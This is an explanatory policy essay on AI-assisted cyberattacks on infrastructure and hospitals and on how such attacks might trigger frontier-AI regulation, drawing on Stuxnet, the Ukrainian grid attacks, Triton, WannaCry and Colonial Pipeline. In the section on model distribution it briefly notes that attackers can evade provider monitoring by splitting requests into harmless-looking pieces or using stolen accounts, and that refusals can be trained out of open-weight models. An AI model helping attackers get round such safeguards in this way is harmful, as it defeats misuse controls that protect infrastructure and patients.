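# AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a trigger for frontier AI regulation

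## How a cyberattack does physical harm, and who can be held responsible

An AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure is an attempt to interrupt power, fuel, water or hospital care by breaking into computers, with an AI model doing part of the attacker's work. Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long. If such an attack succeeded, legislators would probably respond, and their law could bind the company that developed the model, a water utility that left a default password in place, or only the hackers. The first kind of law is called frontier-model regulation. It places binding duties, such as testing, reporting, licensing or liability, on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

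Who can be held responsible depends largely on how the attack caused the harm. For example, the people who can be held responsible for a hijacked pump are not the same as those for a locked patient record.

### Attacks on the equipment

Most companies that run physical equipment have two kinds of computer systems: information technology (IT), which handles email, billing and records, and operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that control the equipment.

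NIST, the American standards agency, explains in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security that the basic unit of such systems is the control loop. A sensor takes a measurement, such as the water level in a tank, and sends it to a controller. The controller compares the measurement with a target value and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that engineers can reprogram. Staff monitor the process and change the targets on a screen, but a loop may repeat every few milliseconds, and nobody approves each step.

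An attacker who gets into OT can therefore send commands to the equipment. The possible incidents NIST lists include changes to commands and alarm thresholds that damage machinery or shut it down, and false readings that hide the changes from staff or lead them to do the wrong thing. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants typically also have a safety system, often separate from the ordinary controls, that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. This makes causing an explosion much harder than stopping a pump. Safety systems don't guarantee protection, however. NIST also lists interference with them as a possible incident, and some newer designs let them communicate with the rest of the plant.

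OT is hard to defend. Its equipment lasts ten to fifteen years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for IT equipment, and many older devices lack encryption or even password protection. A plant has to test a security update before installing it, and may need to schedule an outage for the installation weeks ahead. Isolation used to make up for some of these weaknesses, but companies have since connected their plants to business networks and added remote access.

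Some attacks on OT therefore take little skill. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) warned that pro-Russia hacktivists (politically motivated hackers, usually amateurs) were targeting small OT systems in water, dams, energy and farming, mostly with unsophisticated techniques. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) says that in 2025 hacktivists opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam and stopped a small Polish hydropower plant, in both cases through control equipment exposed to the internet.

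### Attacks on the office computers

An attacker can also stop a service without touching the equipment. Criminals mostly use ransomware, software that locks people out of their own systems so that the criminals can demand payment for restoring access. Data-wiping malware, or a wiper, destroys the data and involves no ransom. If either one disables the office network, the operator (the utility, company or hospital that runs the infrastructure) may have to stop the service because its physical work depends on a lost system. It may also choose to stop for fear that the intruder will reach the equipment next, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021. CISA's *Rising Ransomware Threat To Operational Technology Assets* (2021) describes how intruders can use connections between the networks to move from IT into OT, and how an intrusion into IT can disrupt critical operations even if it never reaches OT.

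The harm a cyberattack does depends on whether people can do the affected work by hand. Ginter and colleagues describe attacks in 2025 that crippled the Russian system for tracking animal products. Some meat-packing plants switched to printed certificates and kept receiving meat. Others were so automated that they had no manual fallback and stopped processing for days.

Ginter and his coauthors estimate that attackers have historically compromised OT in about 30 percent of the cyberattacks with physical consequences. Another 30 percent involved precautionary shutdowns, 30 percent involved dependence on disabled IT, and the remaining 10 percent involved trouble at a supplier or customer. Precaution and dependence on IT together therefore stopped physical work about twice as often as compromised OT did. The estimate is rough, and the shares for power and water alone could be quite different,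 because only seven of the 57 attacks counted worldwide in 2025 hit oil and gas, water, electricity or mining and metals. About 65 percent of that year's incident reports did not explain how the attack stopped work, and Ginter and his coauthors no longer track this. Ginter's employer, Waterfall Security Solutions, also sells hardware for separating OT from office networks.

The malware attackers choose does not determine which systems are harmed. Ginter and colleagues write that in December 2025, Russian state attackers broke into more than 30 small Polish wind and solar sites, ran data-wiping malware on control computers and corrupted the built-in software of other devices, but the power stayed on.

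### Why hospitals are exposed

Hospitals have some operational technology, in ventilation and other building systems, but treatment depends mostly on information systems such as electronic records, imaging, medication dispensing and patient monitoring. Fortune (2024), reporting on an attack on the Ascension hospital chain, noted that hospital IT staff typically take records and appointment systems offline to keep ransomware from spreading. Doctors and nurses then lose access to those systems even if the attacker never reaches them.

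Hospitals that lose their computer systems fall back on "downtime procedures." In April 2026, staff at Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts used handwritten records, paper orders and faxes (The Boston Globe, 2026). KFF Health News' *Experts*, an article on the Ascension attack, quotes the view that most emergency plans allow for one to three days offline. Ascension announced on June 14, 2024 that it had restored electronic records across its network, more than five weeks after losing them. During the outage, an intensive-care nurse in Wichita nearly gave a patient the wrong medication.

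Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces*, estimated the effect of ransomware attacks on hospital patients by linking a database of attacks to billing records from Medicare, the US public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. The working-paper version, by McGlave and colleagues, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers compared each attacked hospital, before and during the attack, with others in the same state but outside its referral region, because the nearest hospitals take in diverted patients. According to the published abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospital volume fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, in-hospital mortality rose by 34 to 38 percent.

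A change in who was arriving cannot account for that mortality figure, because these patients were already in the hospital before anyone diverted an ambulance. But the figure covers only Medicare patients, and attacks vary widely in severity.

The disruption spreads to other hospitals too. A study highlighted by the American Hospital Association (2023) found that two neighboring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases during a month-long attack on four hospitals. McGlave and colleagues found that neighboring hospitals absorbed most of the displaced patients but had no detectable rise in deaths.

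Ginter and colleagues exclude hospitals from their count of attacks because hospital systems and defenses have little in common with those of industrial sites. The omission matters for AI policy because a model may help cause deaths just by assisting with an ordinary intrusion into a hospital's office systems, which requires no knowledge of turbines or water treatment.

### Attacker, operator, supplier

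After an attack, blame can go to the people who carried it out, to the operator whose defenses failed, or to a supplier of the software or tools involved.

Governments prosecute and sanction attackers. Both measures require attribution, which means establishing who carried out the attack, and both are less effective when the attackers live under a government that tolerates or employs them. Ginter and colleagues note that hacktivists have become hard to tell apart from state hackers, since some groups now act with at least a government's approval.

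For the operator, the matching response is sector security rules, which impose binding cybersecurity duties on everyone in one industry, such as pipelines or water. The reasoning is that a competent utility would have withstood the attack. Four US agencies came close to this view in a fact sheet on OT. They warned that poor cyber hygiene could let even elementary intrusions cause physical damage, the trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported. They also urged operators to take OT off the public internet, replace default passwords and secure remote access. Sector security rules would make this advice compulsory.

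CISA's fact sheet, *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, addresses suppliers through their customers, by referring operators to guidance on buying components that are "Secure by Design", meaning that the manufacturer built the security in. A legal duty on suppliers would shift the work of securing components from operators to manufacturers. The law would forbid manufacturers to ship products with a default password, instead of telling thousands of small utilities to change it.

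A PLC manufacturer sold its product to the victim, who can complain that it was easy to break into, but the customer of a model provider, the company that develops an AI model and offers it for use, was the attacker. The case for holding the provider responsible therefore rests largely on uplift, which is what an attacker can do with a model beyond what the same attacker could do without it. Someone who types a default password into an exposed controller hardly needs AI, and even if a model wrote the script, a manual might have worked as well. Uplift is greater where a model lets amateurs do what used to take a trained team, or lets one team attack a hundred utilities in the time it once needed for one. It is hard to establish after an attack, because investigators can't observe what the attacker could have done without the model.

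How a provider distributes its model affects what a law could require of the provider. If the model runs on the provider's own servers, every request passes through them, so the provider can refuse requests, monitor for misuse, close accounts and keep records that later help with attribution. These measures can fail, because an attacker can break a job into harmless-looking pieces or use a stolen account, but a regulator can require and inspect them for as long as the service runs.

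Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines. The developer does not see what users do, cannot recall the copies, and has no sure way to stop someone from training the refusals out. A legal duty on the developer therefore has to apply mostly before release, to testing and the decision whether to publish at all. Investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. An attack from abroad with an open-weight model could lead legislators to pass rules that in practice bind only domestic companies whose models had no part in it.

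### When an event counts as a trigger

An attack triggers a regulation if it makes the regulation come sooner, impose stricter requirements or cover someone it would otherwise have missed. Scholars commonly hold that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals, according to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007). But *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) notes that Hurricane Katrina may have produced no significant regulatory change, and that the American acid rain program of 1990 came without a preceding crisis. Four tests help distinguish triggers from coincidences: the order of dates, citation of the event, changes of position, and whether the rule binds the party that the event implicated.

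Dates are the easiest to check. The political scientist Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, cites earlier research that found the American civilian nuclear option dead, for practical purposes, by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident that many people believe caused the industry's collapse. An observer can also judge too early. Birkland has looked for effects in the two years after an event, and holds that nobody can tell how much the event mattered until they appear. For the attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026, that period ends in the summer of 2028.

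Citation means that the rule's text or its sponsors give the attack as a reason. This is weak evidence, because advocates attach ready-made proposals to whatever event occurs. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but according to Birkland, many if not most of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years.

A change of position is harder to fake. For example, a legislator who opposed mandatory testing of AI models before the attack might vote for it afterwards, or a company might drop its objections to a bill. An old proposal can meet this test if it gains new support. Birkland accepts that events sometimes break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, and a bill that has sat in committee for years may move because a few opponents dropped their opposition.

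A law can meet all of these conditions and still leave out the party whose conduct the attack called into question. Birkland's work on school shootings illustrates how this can happen. After the killings at Columbine High School in 1999, journalists and members of Congress blamed guns, violent entertainment, lax parents and underfunded school programs. Congress eventually passed laws that provided harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security and violence prevention. Birkland attributes this partly to constitutional limits on Congress's power. A similar response to a cyberattack would punish the attacker and give the operator money, but require no change from the suppliers.

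## 2010 to 2020: attacks on power stations and hospitals before AI

Before AI models could write working code, a cyberattack on industrial equipment required a team of specialists, months of preparation and detailed knowledge of the target site. The best-documented cases are Stuxnet, two power cuts in Ukraine and an attack on the safety system of a Saudi plant. WannaCry, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts in 2017, needed far less knowledge of its victims. It also led to the first large dispute over whether the maker of a hacking tool was to blame for how others used it.

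### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, built to sabotage the centrifuges that enrich uranium at Natanz, in Iran. It changed the code on PLCs to make the machinery run outside its limits, and it hid the changes from the plant's engineers. A Belarusian antivirus company reported it in June 2010, after it circulated unnoticed for more than two years.

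The *Stuxnet Dossier*, a technical analysis that the security company Symantec published in February 2011, roughly estimates that building the Stuxnet worm took five to ten core developers six months, plus the work of testers and managers. The developers needed the plant's design documents and a test setup with the same industrial hardware. They also used four flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched and two stolen digital certificates that made their files look legitimate. Symantec's analysts thought a thief might have entered the offices of two companies to get the certificates, but they called their whole reconstruction speculation based on the worm's features.

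The whole project took longer than six months. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an older version of Stuxnet that was in development as early as November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. It closed valves to damage the centrifuges. In *To kill a centrifuge*, the industrial-security consultant Ralph Langner considers the later version, which changed the speed of the rotors, simple by comparison.

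It is hard to say how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security, in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, noted that Iran's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010. Staff may have replaced the broken machines quickly. Up to ten percent of the centrifuges failed in a normal year, and the plant's design allowed for it.

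No government has admitted building Stuxnet, though journalists have widely reported it as a joint American and Israeli operation. The public response came mostly from suppliers. Microsoft began patching the flaws in August 2010, and Verisign revoked the stolen certificates. By late September the worm had reached about 100,000 computers, roughly 40 percent of them outside Iran, but its developers had designed it to sabotage only one industrial setup.

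### The power cuts in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, hackers switched off substations at three Ukrainian electricity distributors within half an hour of each other. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, until staff restored it manually. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American power industry's information-sharing center, E-ISAC, rates the effect on the national grid as low. The distributors, however, were still running with limited control systems two months later.

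The hackers got in through malicious email attachments and probably spent six months or more inside the networks. Malware helped them enter and slowed the repairs, but they cut the power themselves by operating the companies' control software. SANS and E-ISAC considered the hackers' greatest strength to be their ability to study the networks for months and then coordinate an attack on several sites, rather than their tools or technical expertise. The companies apparently did not require a second login check for remote connections to the control network, and nobody seems to have monitored that network for intruders. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia's security services shortly after the attack.

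A second attack, on December 17, 2016, cut off a transmission substation near Kyiv for about an hour, and with it roughly a fifth of the city's power consumption. This time the attackers had automated the switching. The security companies ESET and Dragos, which analyzed the malware in 2017, found that it could send commands in the grid's own communication protocols, so nobody had to operate a hijacked control screen. Writing it required engineers who understood those protocols. Dragos concluded in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment, so that restoring the power might damage the grid, but had failed because of their own mistakes.

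It is less clear how long the second attack took to prepare, but American prosecutors attribute both attacks to the same unit of Russian military intelligence, which had a year between the two. In October 2020, almost five years after the first power cut, a US grand jury indicted six of the unit's officers for these and other attacks. The officers were in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens.

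### Triton

The 2017 attack on a Saudi refinery was potentially more dangerous because the intruders attacked the safety system, the last automatic protection against an explosion or a release of toxic gas. Their malware, Triton, targeted safety controllers made by the French company Schneider Electric. To write it, they had to work out the controllers' unpublished protocol. The security company FireEye reported that the intruders spent almost a year in the plant's networks before they reached the computer that engineers used to program the safety system.

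The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down twice, in June and August 2017. Nobody was hurt. The attackers probably did not want a shutdown, since it led investigators to the malware.

In October 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute over the Triton malware. In March 2022 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of the institute. Prosecutors alleged that Gladkikh and others had designed the malware to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal, and that he later tried to break into an American company that ran similar refineries.

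Getting into a network was seldom the hardest part of these attacks. In Ukraine, email attachments were enough. Most of the effort went into learning how a particular plant worked and writing software for unusual equipment, which suggests that an AI model would have to help with those tasks to make a difference. A model that could read the manuals and write the code would save much of that labor, though it could not supply a test rig or stolen plans. Even these well-resourced teams caused outages that lasted only hours.

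### WannaCry and the English hospitals

WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself through a flaw in Windows file sharing. Starting on May 12, 2017, it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It used an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published a month earlier. The exploit is believed to come from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, although The Hill reported in December 2017 that the NSA had not confirmed this.

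WannaCry badly disrupted England's National Health Service (NHS), though the NHS was not a specific target. According to *Investigation* (2017), by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the organizations that run NHS hospitals and ambulances. It locked 34 trusts out of devices. The other 46 lost services mostly because they had shut down systems as a precaution or shared systems with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

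NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments, not counting follow-ups. With follow-ups included, the estimate was about 19,494. At least 139 patients with suspected cancer had urgent referrals cancelled. Five hospitals diverted emergency patients, but nobody counted how many. The outbreak could have been much worse, but on the first evening a security researcher found and activated a "kill switch" in the code that stopped it from locking more computers.

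NHS organizations reported no harm to patients, but this is weak evidence because staff can rarely tell whether a particular patient would have survived with working computers. Ghafur and colleagues at Imperial College London later compared hospital records and found no rise in deaths, though they called mortality a crude measure of harm. The American study of ransomware found a rise in deaths, but it covered attacks that hospitals could not end with a kill switch.

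### Who was to blame

Two days after the outbreak, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments that stockpile software flaws. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), he compared the theft of the exploit to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted governments to report flaws to the software's maker instead of keeping, selling or exploiting them.

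Microsoft had an interest in this argument because the flaw was in its own product. Smith accepted that technology companies had the "first responsibility" for dealing with such attacks, but described this mainly as a duty to detect attacks and issue patches. Microsoft had released the patch on March 14, two months before the outbreak, and Smith said that customers who didn't install updates could not protect themselves. He had already made the same demand of governments in February, in Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), which proposed international rules to protect civilians from state hacking.

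British auditors focused on the hospitals. Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, called the attack relatively unsophisticated and said basic security practice could have prevented it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reprinted his statement in *NHS cyber attack*. Most infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but lacked the March patch. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had told trusts on March 17 and again on April 28 to install it. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

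But the audit puts only part of the blame on local managers. NHS Digital had no power to make a trust fix anything, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed its advice. Some MRI scanners ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching. Hospitals could not update these machines themselves, and the vendors' support was often poor. The trusts could still have isolated the scanners from their networks, though this would have been less convenient.

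In December 2017 the White House named North Korea as the attacker, and Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan joined it. At the press briefing a reporter asked Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, how much the NSA was to blame. He replied, "No, not at all," and argued that the North Koreans had turned a vulnerability into a weapon and used it recklessly. But he conceded that the government needed to protect its tools better.

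Another reporter raised the question of uplift by asking whether the attack would have been significantly weaker without the leaked flaws. Bossert responded by describing how the government decides which flaws to disclose. The attack probably would have been significantly weaker, because the exploit let WannaCry spread without anyone opening an attachment. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had warned Microsoft about the flaw once it learned of the theft, which would explain why Microsoft released a patch before the leak. The NSA's silence until then left Windows users exposed for years, but by May 2017 an organization that kept its computers up to date had the free patch and was safe from this exploit.

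The case is only a partial precedent for AI companies. The NSA had its tool stolen and could plead national security, whereas a model provider sells access to the public. But a provider may be harder to implicate, because investigators could recognize the leaked exploit inside WannaCry, while code that a model wrote for an attacker usually has no such identifying feature.

### What changed after WannaCry

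Naming North Korea had few immediate consequences. Bossert admitted that the US had little room for further pressure. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, in 2018, and two more North Koreans in an indictment unsealed in 2021.

The NHS moved £21 million of its existing technology budgets into security at major trauma centers, and built a system for checking whether trusts had acted on security alerts. The Department of Health told trusts to replace or actively manage unsupported software by April 2018. In May 2018 larger health providers also came under binding security rules, with fines of up to £17 million. Those rules implemented a European directive of July 2016, so they were not a response to WannaCry.

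In the United States, the main change was to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which agencies use to decide whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw or keep it for spying and hacking. The process had existed for years, mostly in secret, when the White House published its rules on November 15, 2017, in *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. The rules favor disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, attributes the publication partly to criticism over attacks that had allegedly exploited withheld flaws.

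This looks like a real but modest effect of WannaCry and the leaks before it. The NSA, which had apparently lost the exploit, runs the secretariat of the process. Five days after the outbreak, senators from both parties introduced the PATCH Act, which would have written the process into law, but Congress never passed it. Bossert said the government disclosed almost 90 percent of the flaws it found, a figure outsiders can't check. A 2019 law requires yearly figures, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 disclosures for fiscal 2023, ten of which were reconsidered cases from earlier years. But the government did not reveal how many flaws it kept, as the journalist Kim Zetter pointed out in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. AI now finds flaws in large numbers,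 which puts new strain on the policy, and Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the process has to change as a result.

Smith's proposed treaty never came about. TechTarget's *Microsoft's Brad Smith urges action on nation-state cyberthreats* reports that 34 companies instead signed a voluntary Cybersecurity Tech Accord in 2018, which Smith announced at a security conference. Neither Britain nor the United States responded to WannaCry by making software companies liable for flaws in their products, or intelligence agencies liable for tools they lose.

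### The grid standards that followed an accident

American power companies already had binding cybersecurity rules by then, as a result of an accidental blackout. On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and a utility's alarm software failed. A joint US-Canadian task force found no evidence that a deliberate attack had caused the blackout, but 13 of its 46 recommendations dealt with physical and cyber security. It also urged Congress to make the industry's reliability standards mandatory, with penalties.

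Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which explicitly included cybersecurity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry's standards body, wrote the rules, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the first eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (NERC CIP) standards in January 2008. Violators could be fined up to a million dollars a day.

The blackout triggered the passage of an old proposal. Bills for mandatory reliability standards had failed in Congress for years, and NERC had adopted a temporary cybersecurity standard the same month as the blackout, but the industry lacked a regulator with the power to enforce its rules. When WannaCry struck, American legislators had no similar proposal ready to pass, and most American voters were unaffected.

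The standards cover the high-voltage grid and large power stations but not local distribution, which the 2005 law leaves out. Local distribution is the part of the system that hackers switched off in the first Ukrainian attack, in December 2015. The federal commission cited that attack in July 2016 when it asked whether to tighten the rules for control centers, but it had no authority to extend them to local distribution.

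## 2021 to 2022: Colonial Pipeline and the rules that followed

The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 emptied gas stations across the Southeast, whereas WannaCry had barely affected most American voters. Three weeks later, the federal government imposed binding cybersecurity duties on pipeline companies for the first time. Nothing suggests that the hackers used AI. The case is the clearest American example of a cyberattack that quickly led to new rules. Most of those rules applied to operators.

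### From an old remote-access profile to a fuel shortage

Colonial Pipeline Company runs 5,500 miles of pipeline between the refineries of the Gulf Coast and New York Harbor and carries about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel. On April 29, 2021, an intruder logged into its network with an employee's username and password. Carmakal (2021), in *Prepared Statement*, described the break-in to a House committee on behalf of Mandiant, the security company that helped Colonial respond. The intruder came in through an old profile on the company's virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to connect from outside. The profile did not require a second login factor, such as a one-time passcode. Colonial had not intended the profile to be in use and had not found it in its own security tests.

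The intruder copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and then locked the office systems with ransomware from DarkSide, a criminal business that first appeared in August 2020. DarkSide's owners gave affiliates the software and a website for publishing stolen data. The affiliates broke into companies and shared the ransoms with the owners. Carmakal noted that the affiliates varied in technical skill. A criminal service could therefore make weaker hackers more capable without any AI.

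An employee found the ransom note just before five in the morning on Friday, May 7. The control center's supervisor ordered a halt, and by 6:10 staff had shut down the whole pipeline. Colonial's chief executive said in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021) that the shutdown was meant to keep the malware out of the operational technology systems. Mandiant later found no evidence that the intruder had reached those systems.

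Colonial stopped the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed closed for five days. At a hearing on June 8, transcribed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), Blount said the closure lasted that long because Colonial needed some of its locked IT systems to restart safely, and preparing to run the entire pipeline by hand would have taken longer than repairing them. Staff did run small sections manually, but many of the people who had once operated the pipeline that way had retired.

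Colonial decided to negotiate on the first evening and paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million, the next day. Blount knew the FBI advises against paying, but he said he wanted every available tool for restoring service because nobody could yet tell how much of the network the hackers had damaged. The decryption tool Colonial bought worked imperfectly. The company also had good backups, but checking them took days. It began returning all its lines to service on the evening of May 12, and a month later it was still restoring seven finance systems.

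On June 7 the Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins. That was 85 percent of the coins, but they were worth only about $2.3 million because the price of bitcoin had fallen.

By then the shortage was over. Senator Josh Hawley said at the hearing that nearly 16,000 gas stations had run out of fuel. Drivers made the shortage worse by buying more than they needed, and Blount described people filling garbage bags with gasoline and fighting in line at the pumps. The government relaxed limits on truck weights and drivers' working hours to move more fuel by road. *Cybersecurity Policy Responses to the Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attack* (Wood, 2023) notes that these alternatives were slow to organize.

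### Blame for the hackers and for Colonial

President Biden mostly blamed the criminals. On May 10 he said there was no evidence of Russian government involvement, but that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this" because the hackers were there. His staff also criticized the victims. The White House's *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) listed "insufficient cybersecurity defenses" among the things the Colonial attack and other recent incidents had in common. A senior official told reporters that a laissez-faire attitude to cybersecurity and poor software security were common threads (S&P Global, 2021).

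DarkSide told its affiliates on May 13 that it was closing. It had lost access to its servers and cited pressure from law enforcement and the United States. In November the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about DarkSide's leaders. Russian police arrested several members of another ransomware gang in January 2022, and an American official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, which ended most hope of further cooperation.

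At the Senate hearing, members of both parties called Colonial a victim, but they disagreed about how far that excused it. Senator Maggie Hassan told Blount that a company aware of how critical its product was should have protected it accordingly. Hawley pointed out that Colonial had paid its owners $670 million in 2018, more than its net income for the year. Blount replied that Colonial had spent over $200 million on IT in five years, but did not say how much went to security.

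Hawley also asked why Colonial had not taken up a voluntary security review by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security. Blount said that the pandemic and an office move had delayed it. He doubted that a review based on a questionnaire would have found the old VPN profile.

Senator Ron Johnson took Colonial's side, telling Blount, "You are not the bad guy here." Johnson thought government standards would go out of date and regulators would end up penalizing companies for being victims of crime. He preferred private certification, with insurance premiums that depended on the results. Senator Jacky Rosen touched on suppliers when she described her bill, which would have created a voluntary program to test products used in the power grid.

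In May 2022, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal pipeline safety regulator, proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million against Colonial. Its inspectors had examined Colonial's control rooms in 2020, before the attack. PHMSA's main complaint was that Colonial had not prepared adequately to shut down and restart the pipeline manually, which it argued had made the shortages worse. The complaint was not about the old VPN profile. In *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, the law firm Vinson & Elkins objected that an operator might reasonably want to assess an attack before running anything by hand, and suggested that PHMSA was stretching a safety mandate for political ends. But PHMSA had a point about preparation, since Colonial could not have run the whole pipeline manually that week even if it had wanted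 to.

Customers also sued Colonial, accusing it of failing to secure its systems. Drivers who had paid more for gasoline brought one proposed class action, and a North Carolina gas station brought another on behalf of more than 11,000 stations. A federal court in Georgia dismissed the drivers' case in June 2022. Privacy World's *Federal Court Dismisses Colonial Pipeline Cybersecurity Litigation* (2022) reports that the court found no duty under Georgia law to keep fuel flowing during a ransomware attack. The court agreed with Colonial that the company was not a public utility, and held that breaking industry security standards would not by itself establish a legal duty. Manins's *Ga. Judge Axes Gas Station's Class Suit Over Pipeline Hack* (2022) reports that the gas stations lost the following month for the same basic reason. These were trial-court rulings on one state's law, but they left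 the public with little recourse against the operator except through regulators.

### An executive order written for a different attack

On May 12, the day Colonial restarted its pipeline, Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on improving the nation's cybersecurity. Officials had been preparing it for about three months, although its timing made it look like a response to the shortages.

They were responding to the SolarWinds breach, which became public in December 2020. Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in updates to network-management software made by the Texas company SolarWinds, which its customers then installed. Defense One's *White House Prepping Multi-Part Executive Order on SolarWinds Hack* (2021) reported in February that the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response,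 later said that work on the order had started in the "second or third week of the administration," according to MeriTalk. Before the Colonial attack, homeland security officials were also telling reporters about "close to a dozen" planned actions, according to The Hill's *Officials say executive order with 'a dozen' actions forthcoming after SolarWinds*.

The order's contents fit SolarWinds much better than Colonial. Biden created a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents and assigned it SolarWinds as its first case. He also required federal agencies to use a second login factor. That would have helped at Colonial, but he could not impose it on a private pipeline company by executive order, so he only encouraged companies to follow the government's example.

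The government used its power as a customer to set requirements for its software suppliers, so suppliers with no federal sales had no new duties. NIST had to write guidance on secure software development, and federal suppliers would have to attest that they followed it. They would also have to give buyers a list of the components in their products, known as a software bill of materials. IT companies with federal contracts would have to report cyber incidents that affected the government. The White House budget office told agencies in 2022 to collect the attestations, but in January 2026 it withdrew that instruction and left the matter to each agency.

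The Colonial attack may have brought the signing forward by a few days, and it certainly gave officials a better-known example. On the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Executive Order* (2021), an official introduced the order by citing the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange email server breaches "and now the Colonial Pipeline incident." Given the dates, this mention is weak evidence that Colonial caused the order.

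### The pipeline directives

The TSA issued its first pipeline cybersecurity directive on May 27, 2021. About 100 of the most important pipeline companies had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and compare their practices with the TSA's existing guidelines. They then had to report any gaps and how they planned to close them.

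The directive was not very demanding. Blount told senators Colonial's own response to the attack had matched it almost exactly. Senator Rob Portman pointed out that the directive still did not require companies to follow basic security practices. Blount said more standards would help, especially for smaller companies.

In July the TSA issued a second directive, which did require security measures. Companies had to protect IT and OT against ransomware and other known threats, write a contingency and recovery plan, and have the design of their networks reviewed. The TSA kept most of the details confidential so that hackers could not use them.

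Pipeline companies complained that the July directive was too prescriptive, with short deadlines and measures better suited to office computers than to industrial equipment. The complaint had some merit, because equipment is hard to update while it is in use. After consulting the industry, the TSA rewrote the directive in July 2022. The new version set outcomes and let each company propose how to achieve them in a plan that the TSA had to approve. One required outcome was that OT could keep running safely if hackers compromised the IT network, which Colonial had been unable to ensure. The TSA also extended the time for reporting incidents from 12 to 24 hours.

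The revision gave companies more freedom but did not make the duties voluntary again. A later version also required companies to test at least two objectives of their incident response plans every year. In SecurityWeek, a director at Dragos praised the flexibility of the rules, although Dragos sells security for industrial systems and Colonial had hired it after the attack.

### Why three weeks were enough

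The TSA could act without waiting for Congress. It can issue a security directive without public comment if it decides that transportation security requires immediate action, but the directive lapses after 90 days unless a federal oversight board approves it. Portman noted that a 2007 law also appeared to give the TSA authority over pipeline security. Even so, the agency had relied on voluntary guidelines for more than a decade.

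The Transportation Security Administration also had only 100 companies to deal with, so officials could contact and inspect each one. That would be impossible with tens of thousands of small utilities. The Environmental Protection Agency later tried to use its existing powers over water systems and had to withdraw its rule.

Security specialists had recommended a second login factor for years, and Blount readily agreed that companies should use one. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already criticized the TSA's pipeline guidelines and found that the agency's pipeline security staff had once shrunk to a single person.

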